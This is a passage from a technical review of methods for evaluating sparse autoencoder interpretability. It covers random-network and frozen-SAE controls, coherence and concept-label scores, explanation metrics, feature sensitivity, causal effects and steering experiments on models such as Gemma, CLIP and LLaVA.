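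Heap and colleagues describe the general case with a small model. Suppose each input vector is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ lists the features present in the input and is mostly zeros, and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

The features in $\mathbf{z}$ are still present and sparse. Only their directions have changed, and an SAE can be trained on the output to find the new ones. In other experiments with synthetic data, a random two-layer network even made Gaussian noise easier to represent with few active latents. The researchers leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve sparse structure or create it.

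To tell simple latents from more abstract ones, they measured how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t ,$$

which is 0 for a latent that is active on only one token. The "record" latent has an entropy of 0.001. A latent in the same layer of the trained model, which responds to numbers in addresses and similar identifiers, has an entropy of 0.414 and an explanation score of 0.957.

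Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the random ones. In the random models, latents with higher entropy also tended to have lower explanation scores, while the trained model had some latents for which both were high. Training therefore made a difference that the average explanation score did not show.

These results probably extend to intruder detection, since a judge who sees "record" highlighted in four texts will easily spot a fifth with something else highlighted. They may not extend to scores that embed whole texts. Texts about publication records and refineries share little besides the word "record", so the latent's WinRate might be close to chance.

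#### Freezing half of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network but made parts of the SAE random. They worked mainly with layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of which were active per token in the main comparison. They tested a frozen encoder, a frozen decoder, and a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

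To score a latent, GPT-4o-mini described it from up to 15 of its top texts. A second copy then used the description to decide which of 100 new texts activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. One type of SAE had an average accuracy of 0.90 over 200 latents when fully trained and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder.

The researchers conclude that a high explanation score isn't evidence of meaningful learning, but the soft-frozen decoder leaves considerable room to learn. A direction that has moved as far as the constraint allows has the form $0.8\,\mathbf{d}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{d}_0$ is its starting point and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to it. So it can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with whatever direction training favours, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about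 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within reach of any latent is below $10^{-315}$, which makes an exact match practically impossible but still allows a partial one.

A bigger problem is that the encoder trains freely in both versions with a restricted decoder. Whether an explanation is right depends on when the latent is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen encoder is therefore a better control for explanation scores, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Learned activation patterns do seem easier to explain than random ones.

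The trained network is probably why even 30% of the latents scored well. If it gives similar texts similar vectors, a random direction will sometimes pick out a group of related texts, as in BERT.

The frozen SAEs also did fairly well on other common tests. In the table, probing is the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts a concept, such as sentiment, from a single latent. Editing measures how well changing the latents alters one fact about a subject without altering others.

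| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this comparison uses the best frozen SAE for each test. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing, trailing by 0.03, but does much worse on editing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, full training did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on variance explained.

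Variance explained alone doesn't show that an SAE has learned the true features either. In a test on synthetic data, the researchers knew the 3,200 true feature directions. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

### Coherence scores

Explanation scores can fail to separate trained from random systems for reasons specific to those scores, such as a judge that is good at describing single words. Their failure therefore doesn't show whether similarity scores have the same weakness. Korznikov and colleagues touched on this question when they visually compared the top-activating images of trained and untrained SAEs on four layers of CLIP. Some trained latents in two of the layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were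 ambiguous.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison quantitatively in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained four types of SAE, with between 128 and 4,096 latents, on CLIP's vectors for two image collections, CUB (photographs of birds, with labels for 312 attributes such as a striped breast) and COCO (everyday scenes, with labels for 80 kinds of object). They calculated the MonoSemanticity score (MS) and other measures for the trained SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE and random activations.

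MS barely changed between the three conditions on either collection. FMS, which trains a predictor to relate latents to labelled concepts, separated the conditions on COCO but not on CUB. CKNNA, which measures how well the latents preserve the neighbourhoods of the original vectors, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

MS may still be able to detect training in other settings. On ImageNet, latents averaged about 0.2 in the best cases, while random sets of images would have averaged about 0.01. Two aspects of the newer comparison may have made a difference harder to see. Most of the SAEs kept 32 latents active per image. In those with 128 latents, the average latent was therefore active on a quarter of the images, and a set that large is unlikely to be very coherent. Also, every image in CUB shows a bird, so even random pairs are fairly similar.

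Klotz and colleagues also acknowledge that MS was designed for single latents, not whole SAEs. An average could hide a minority of latents that became much more coherent with training. But studies report the average MS as evidence for SAEs, and in these tests the average would have looked about as good without training.

#### Scores based on labelled concepts

Two measures that Klotz and colleagues devised did separate the three conditions. Both begin by matching latents to the labels. For each attribute, a program finds the latent whose active images best agree with the images that have the label, as measured by

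$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the latent's active images that have the label and $R$ is the share of the labelled images on which it is active. Suppose a latent is active on 40 images, 30 of which show a striped breast, and the collection has 60 such images. Then $P$ is 0.75, $R$ is 0.5 and $F_1$ is 0.6. Because several latents may represent one attribute, the program can also combine up to three of them.

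The average $F_1$ over all attributes dropped clearly for the untrained SAE and for random activations, but not to zero. Picking the best of many latents always finds some agreement by luck, and the untrained SAE's score rose steadily with the number of latents. The team therefore subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size before comparing SAEs of different sizes. Otherwise, a larger SAE could look better even if it had learned nothing more.

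The second measure, TAPAScore, uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute. An image generator edited the photographs, for example by giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella from a scene. The score rises if the latents matched to an added attribute switch on and those matched to a removed attribute switch off. It was close to zero for both the untrained SAE and random activations, which made it the clearest of all the measures. However, it depends on the labels, so it can't assess a latent for a concept that nobody labelled.

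#### Specific features without a learned dictionary

A control can also show which property of an SAE produces a good score. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studied AlphaEarth, a Google model that represents each 10-metre square of land by a vector of 64 numbers. The paper's SAEs had 1,024 latents, with about 16 active per square.

The team compared each latent with 20 groups of concepts from existing maps, such as water or cropland. A latent counted as aligned with a group if its activation separated the squares of at least one of the group's map classes from others with an AUROC of 0.65 or more. (They also accepted latents that mark a class by being inactive on it.) They then checked how many of 159 map classes at least one latent could identify, using a lower cutoff of 0.60:

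| Representation | Groups aligned with each unit | Classes covered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth's own dimensions | 12 (median) | 151 | 32.5% |
| Principal components | 9 (median) | 153 | 69.6% |
| SAE with frozen decoder | 0 or 1 for 89% of latents | 129 | 77.5% |
| Fully trained BatchTopK SAE | 0 or 1 for 94% of latents | 140 | 97.3% |

(The last column uses 16 dimensions, components or active latents.)

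The trained SAE looks far more monosemantic than AlphaEarth's own dimensions, but so does the SAE with random directions, and a Matryoshka SAE scored slightly below it, at 88%. Benson and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. Suppose a latent is active on a share $p$ of the squares in a class and never outside it. Its AUROC is $p + (1-p)/2$, because inactive squares tie and a tie counts as half a win. The AUROC therefore reaches 0.65 only if $p$ is at least 0.3. The average latent is active on 1.6% of all squares, so most latents align with no group. That was true of 80% of the Matryoshka latents, which therefore counted as specific without matching any known concept.

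The team also calculated two monosemanticity scores that Betti and colleagues had used for models of geographic coordinates, MS and a geographic variant of it. On average, the trained SAEs scored only slightly higher than the SAE with a frozen decoder. If a latent's MS is higher than that of a unit equally active on every input, the inputs that activate the latent are unusually similar. But this suggests that learning the directions caused the similarity only if the score is also higher than with the frozen decoder.

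Training barely increased the latents' specificity, but it made them much better at reconstructing AlphaEarth's vectors. The trained SAE left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with about 22% for the frozen decoder.

### Structure that comes from the data

A defender of coherence scores could reply that these controls are too strict. On this view, the "record" latent responds to one thing, so its score should be high. Words are part of the data, and a random network that keeps different words distinct has preserved real information about the data. Heap and colleagues similarly argue that a random network still performs a simple computation, which an SAE may describe faithfully.

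This is a good defence of the claim that a unit's top inputs share a concept, which is all WinRate and MS were meant to measure. But it doesn't show that the network learned the concept, because a unit's top inputs can share a concept even in a network that learned nothing. A trained network may contain a "record" latent too, and its high score can't show whether training contributed anything.

In the satellite data, Benson and colleagues took the 2,000 patches of land that most strongly activated one of their latents and found that 80% had a tropical rainforest climate. For another latent, 91% had a subarctic or continental climate. These latents might represent location rather than climate or forest type. When the team divided forest patches into compact regions at random, the regions agreed with climate and vegetation maps about as well as the latents did. Places near each other usually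 have similar climates, so any latent that responds mainly to one part of the world will have a coherent top set.

Similar scores don't show that training achieved nothing, either. Heap and colleagues reject that reading of their results, and the difference in entropy supports them. They also point to earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Chess may differ because a concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, isn't visible in any single move, so a network has to work it out, whereas the word "record" is already in the input.

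Random networks are therefore a more informative control for concepts that no single token reveals. For example, if the non-activating examples for the river-bank latent were about financial banks, a random network would need to do more than preserve the identity of the word "bank" to score well. On the usual tests, single-token latents already score close to 1, so trained networks have little room to do better.

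A high score supports the claim that a unit's top-activating inputs are alike in some respect. The amount by which it exceeds the score of a suitable control is evidence of what training added.

### Controls to report

No single control can rule out every alternative. A report that uses coherence scores as evidence of learning should include these:

1. **Shuffled activations.** Randomly reassign each latent's activations to different inputs and calculate the score again. The latent is still active equally often and equally strongly, so this gives the chance level for a latent of that sparsity.
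2. **An SAE with random parts.** It should have the same number of latents as the trained SAE and the same number active per input. A frozen encoder is especially useful for coherence scores, because they depend on the activations. A frozen decoder shows whether learned directions matter.
3. **The same SAE training on a random network.** The random weights should match the scale of the trained ones. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, networks with matched weights resembled the trained model more closely than untouched initial weights did, so they are the stricter control. Testing with and without the trained embeddings shows how much comes from the input vectors.
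4. **Random directions.** If the study is about a network's own neurons, random mixtures of neurons in the same layer show whether the neurons are special.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the controls on the same data with the same settings, repeating the runs with different random seeds where possible, and reporting the gap for each score separately. The report should also include the number of latents excluded as inactive. In the satellite study, 672 of the Matryoshka SAE's latents could separate at least one class better than chance, compared with 974 for the frozen-decoder SAE, so percentages of the remaining latents cover different shares of the two SAEs.

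Suppose a trained network's latents have an average WinRate of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for an SAE on a random network and 0.50 for shuffled activations. The trained network's latents clearly have similar top inputs, but training the network accounts for only about 0.04 of the 0.20 by which their WinRate exceeds chance.

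## What the top inputs leave out: other activations, missed inputs and effects

Suppose a unit's top 20 images all show dogs, and random-network controls suggest that training produced the likeness. It is tempting to call the unit a dog detector. But that name makes a claim about every image in the dataset and about the unit's role in the network, and 20 images can't settle these questions:

1. Do the images that activate the unit more weakly also show dogs?
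2. Do all pictures of dogs activate the unit?
3. Does the unit affect the network's output?

A unit whose top inputs all involve dogs might also respond weakly to cats, fail to respond to most dog breeds, or have so little influence on later layers that removing it changes nothing. It can have any one of these problems without the others.

### A dog unit that responds to one breed

In an invented dataset of 10,000 images, 1,000 show dogs, and 50 of those show Dalmatians. A unit is active only on the 50 Dalmatian images. Someone who looks at its top 20 images could describe the unit as "Dalmatian" or as "dog", and both descriptions fit all 20.

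To choose between them, a researcher has to compare the description with the unit's activations on the whole dataset. If $A$ is the set of images that activate the unit and $C$ is the set that fit the description, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}.$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. These are the definitions in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, which treats the description as a prediction of when the unit is active. (Klotz and colleagues treated the unit as a prediction of the label, which swaps recall and precision but leaves $F_1$ the same.) The two descriptions score as follows:

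| Measure | "Dalmatian" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.95 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.21 |
| $F_1$ | 1 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.05 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.05 |

Recall is the same for both because it leaves out the 950 dogs that don't activate the unit. AUROC includes them, but they are under 10% of the 9,950 inactive images, so it drops by only 0.05. In a dataset of a million images with the same 1,000 dogs, AUROC would be 0.9995 and IoU would still be 0.05.

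*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* turns this problem into two tests for measures of this kind. Both start from a neuron's correct description and a list of the inputs that fit it. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the listed inputs, which makes the description too specific. The extra-labels test doubles the list by adding random inputs, which makes the description too general. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both tests. A measure passed only if its score dropped by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both real ones from vision and language models and simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

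Only five of the 18 measures passed, the last five in this table. The figures are the percentages of real neurons for which the score dropped:

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
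| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| $F_1$ | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Cosine similarity here compares the list of activations with the list of labels, so it involves no embedding model. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike AUROC, it doesn't improve just because a dataset contains many irrelevant inputs.

Correlation fails when researchers calculate it on a mix of top and random inputs, as OpenAI did in its 2023 project on explaining neurons. The version in the table used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. If a concept is rare, 25 random inputs will hardly ever include one that shows the description is too broad.

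The paper also tested the measures on neurons with a known meaning, such as the output neurons of a classifier. A good measure should score each neuron's correct description above wrong ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of a perfect 1. Cosine similarity came second, but according to the paper it depends heavily on a neuron's average activation. AUROC got 0.77, recall 0.67, and correlation computed on top and random inputs 0.66.

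### What carries over to coherence scores

These tests apply to written descriptions. A coherence score has no description and no labels to remove or add, so recall's failure doesn't prove that WinRate or the MonoSemanticity score (MS) fails too. Coherence scores also don't share recall's preference for general descriptions. Recall would accept "animal" for the Dalmatian unit, whereas similarity scores tend to favour narrow concepts.

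The reason for recall's failure does carry over, because coherence scores also ignore instances of the concept that don't activate the unit. Changing the unit instead of the labels makes this visible. Suppose a dataset contains 100 parrots, pairs of parrots have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.2:

| Unit | WinRate, top 20 | MS | IoU with "parrot" |
|---|---|---|---|
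| Fully active on all 100 parrots | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Fully active on a random 50 parrots | 1 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Fully active on all parrots, and at 30% on 100 unrelated images | 1 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

The top 20 are parrots in all three cases, so WinRate doesn't distinguish the units. MS drops for the third unit because MS includes weak activations. But it can't detect the 50 parrots that the second unit misses, because an average over active images stays the same if a random half of them become inactive.

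The matching tasks share AUROC's weakness. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a concept and a latent responds to only half of those texts. About one in 2,000 non-activating texts then contains the concept, so the missed texts lower the AUROC in example embedding scoring by only about 0.00025. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also classes the two-image task for people as close to AUROC.

WinRate uses random inputs as a baseline to measure how alike ordinary inputs are. It doesn't check whether any of them show the unit's supposed concept, so the baseline doesn't reveal missed instances. Finding those requires a deliberate search for inputs that resemble the top set.

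### Activations below the top set

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images. They set the neurons of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The impact of neuron $k$ on image $x$ is

$$I_k(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta\text{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)\big),$$

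where both changes are shares of the network's total accuracy or loss. They then added up the absolute impacts, starting with the image that activates the neuron most:

| Images included | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 1,000 | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 5,000 | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 25,000 | 77.5% | 84.6% |

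Each of the top 15 images has nearly nine times the impact of the average image, but they are so few that their total impact is tiny. By this measure, a score based on 20 images therefore covers well under 1% of what a typical ResNet-50 neuron does.

Some of the remaining impact may not mean much, because the sum uses absolute values and so counts every small disturbance, whether or not the neuron was helping. The result also depends on neurons being active on many images. Setting an SAE latent to zero has no effect where it is already zero, so if a latent is active on only 23 images, all of its impact comes from those 23.

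A neuron can also respond to a different concept at weaker activations. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Its top images would probably get a high WinRate but include none of the dog-like animals. Neuron 140, by contrast, responds to birds throughout its range, although the kind of bird changes with the strength of the activation. In intruder tests on SAE latents, Paulo and Belrose found lower coherence at weaker activations.

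Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", and fit the weights to the neuron's activations on all images.

#### Asking people about the whole range

People usually judge a description by looking at a neuron's top images, which amounts to measuring recall. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, instead estimated the correlation between activations and people's labels over the whole dataset:

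$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat a_i\,\hat c_i ,$$

where $\hat a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\hat c_i$ records whether the image fits the description, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Labelling all 50,000 images for one description would cost about $600. To reduce the cost, the team used the image–text network SigLIP to predict the labels, then mostly labelled images for which the product $\hat a_i \hat c_i$ was likely to be large. They weighted each image to correct for how much more often they had drawn it than a random sample would have.

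Careless answers were the other difficulty. About 23% of individual judgments were wrong, and if a concept appears in only 50 of 50,000 images, a person with that error rate would wrongly mark about 11,500 others. The team therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the answers. If 5% of images fit the description and two of three people say that an image does, the probability that they are right is only 15%, though a majority vote would count it as certain. Even if all three say yes, the probability is 66%. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), estimated the error rate at 13% from five neurons with clear concepts.

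In the main experiment, the team tested descriptions from five methods for each of 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Even the best method reached a correlation of about 0.2, so its descriptions accounted for roughly 4% of the variance in activation.

The figure may be low because many neurons don't have a single concept, because the descriptions are poor, or because a neuron's activation varies a lot among images that all show its concept. In any of these cases, readers of these descriptions would learn little about how the neurons respond to ordinary images.

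Linear Explanations did best, probably because it was the only one of the five methods that fits the whole range of activations. Oikarinen and Weng had developed that method themselves. It may also have benefited from SigLIP, because one version learns from SigLIP's labels and SigLIP also supplied the starting probabilities for combining people's answers. MAIA and DnD, two recent methods that use large language models, did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to their reliance on top images, which led to overly specific descriptions.

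### Similar texts that don't activate the latent

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for missed inputs without writing a description first. For each latent, the method has four steps:

1. Collect 15 short excerpts that activate the latent, ten of them from the top and five chosen at random with a preference for stronger activations.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
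3. Run the new texts through the network and the SAE.
4. Count how many activate the latent. The share that do is the latent's sensitivity.

The main test used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents whose written explanations scored at least 0.9 on the usual test, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they responded to half or fewer of the new texts. Of those, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

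Each latent's sensitivity is estimated from only ten texts, so chance affects the score. A latent that responds to 70% of suitable texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. One that responds to 90% would almost never do so. The 82 latents probably include some with moderate sensitivity, but the 23 lowest scores are hard to explain by chance.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable texts. To check this, people compared new texts with a latent's original excerpts without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. So most of the failures came from the latents, although the sample was small.

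Sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, averaging between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. One known cause is feature absorption. If an SAE has a latent for mathematics and another for algebra, training can reduce the number of active latents by leaving the mathematics latent inactive whenever the algebra latent is active. The mathematics latent's top texts would still all be about mathematics, so a coherence score would not reveal that it misses algebra texts.

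Tian and colleagues left out latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that often stopped responding to shortened excerpts. This removed 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs. Latents that depend on a long context are therefore mostly missing from the study, and they may be the ones for which a few similar-looking texts are the least reliable evidence.

High sensitivity doesn't confirm a broad label, either. If the excerpts for a latent all mention Dalmatians, GPT-4.1-mini will write more texts about Dalmatians, and the latent can score 1 even if someone has labelled it "dog". Sensitivity here corresponds to precision, which fails the missing-labels test. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also warns that generated inputs never cover every form of a concept and so favour descriptions that are too specific.

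Sensitivity is still useful alongside coherence scores because it needs no description. Researchers who have already embedded a dataset could also try a version that takes less work, finding the inputs closest to the top set's average embedding, excluding the top set itself, and counting how many activate the unit. If a parrot unit is active on only 30 of the 100 nearest pictures, and the other 70 also show parrots, the unit has missed most of the parrot pictures in that group.

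### Effects on the output

A coherence score depends on the inputs and the unit's activations. Replacing every layer after the unit would leave the score unchanged, even if the new layers ignored the unit. The score therefore can't show that the network uses the unit.

Recording the network's outputs as well doesn't necessarily help, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be a layer's activations and $F(\mathbf{h})$ the network's output. Take a direction $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ in which the activations never vary across the observed inputs, and define a second network by

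$$F_{\zeta}(\mathbf{h}) = F(\mathbf{h}) + \boldsymbol{\zeta}\cdot(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{h}_1),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_1$ comes from one of those inputs. The added term is zero for every observed input, so both networks give the same outputs. But if a researcher changes the activations by $\mathbf{u}$, the effects in the two networks differ by $\boldsymbol{\zeta}\cdot\mathbf{u}$, which can be any number. Observations alone can't tell the researcher which network it is. This argument loses its force if the data vary in every direction, as they might in a large dataset. The groups of prompts that Guo and colleagues tested had at most eleven prompts each, so nearly all of a typical intervention lay outside the observed variation.

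In one example, the language model Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the latent most strongly associated with the task barely changed this probability, while zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the broader results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, a linear prediction from observed activations got the direction of the effect right in 17% to 35% of cases. A prediction from the network's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes, was right in 91% to 97%.

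#### Ten selective neurons

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, compared several properties of ten neurons in a large CLIP model. Selectivity is roughly the probability that an image of the neuron's concept activates it more than another image does. Causal impact measures how far CLIP's final vector moves when the neuron's activation is set to zero or doubled. Robustness compares the neuron's average activation on original pictures with that on noisy, scrambled or adversarially altered ones, counting only altered pictures that people still recognised. All three run from 0 to 1. These are four of the ten neurons:

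| Concept | Selectivity | Causal impact | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.168 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 |
| Arabic script | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 |
| Fashion models | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 |

Selectivity was at least 0.999 for all ten, while causal impact ranged from 0.084 to 0.310 and robustness from 0.040 to 0.478. So neurons that separate their concept almost perfectly from other images can still differ a lot in how much they affect the output. (A caption in the thesis gives the Arabic neuron as an example of zero causal impact, but its score is the fourth highest of the ten.)

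Ten neurons are too few to estimate how common such differences are. Bocini also chose them for their high selectivity, so their selectivity was bound to vary little. Causal impact includes any movement of CLIP's vector, even movement unrelated to mushrooms or puppies. Bocini's combined score, calculated without the human ratings, had a correlation of 0.33 with how well people recognised the concepts, which is not statistically significant in a sample this small ($p = 0.35$).

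#### Steering

Steering tests a latent more directly. A researcher adds the latent's direction to the network's activations, or fixes the latent at a chosen value, and observes how the output changes.

Steering with a latent doesn't always change the output in the way its top inputs suggest. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in the language model Qwen3-1.7B whose top texts contain disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity included such a disclaimer. When the researchers added the latent's direction at a high strength, the disclaimers disappeared. At half that strength, the model answered like a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. The result was cleaner for a similar latent in Gemma 2 2B, where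 subtracting the direction made the model speak as a collective "we".

These interventions were large. Even the weaker of the two on Qwen was about a third of the average length of the activation vector, so it may have put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. The effect can also depend on the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.

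In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each SAE for interpretability and steering. For interpretability, a language model described latents and used the descriptions to predict which texts activate them. For steering, a judge rated whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

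The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was highest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and fell to around zero or slightly below for those with the largest number of active latents.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which more than doubled the average steering score for all three models. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from the selection was -0.069. They conclude that interpretability stops mattering among the most effective latents. But a percentage gain depends on the starting point. An SAE that improves from 0.05 to 0.15 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40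 gains 100% but still steers much better. Correlating interpretability with the final scores would have tested the conclusion directly.

The study also compares whole SAEs and uses written explanations, so it can't show whether a latent with a high coherence score is better for steering than one with a low score.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which introduced MS, comes closer to answering this question. The researchers attached an SAE to the CLIP image encoder inside the vision-language model LLaVA. They gave LLaVA a blank white image, asked for a short love poem and increased the value of a latent for pencils. The poem gradually became about pencils. Lowering the latents for knives and laptops made LLaVA omit these objects from its descriptions of photographs.

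For a larger test, they asked LLaVA to name what an image showed in one word, and fixed one latent at a value of 100. They then used CLIP to measure the similarity between the answer and the latent's top 16 images:

| Input | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| White image, 1,000 latents | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 10 latents | 0.211 | 0.263 |

For comparison, ImageNet pictures had an average similarity of 0.283 to their correct class names and 0.185 to random ones. The paper reports an improvement of about 22% over the score without steering. That increase is about half the gap between the average scores for random and correct names.

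The top images therefore helped predict what these latents do when someone forces them to a high value. This doesn't show that LLaVA relies on the same latents when it processes ordinary images. To test that, one could set the latents to zero and measure the loss, as Bricken and colleagues did with their Arabic latent.

The paper recommends using MS to choose latents for steering, but its published averages combine latents with high and low scores. The team steered 1,000 latents on the white image, so plotting each latent's gain in similarity against its MS would show whether latents with higher scores work better.
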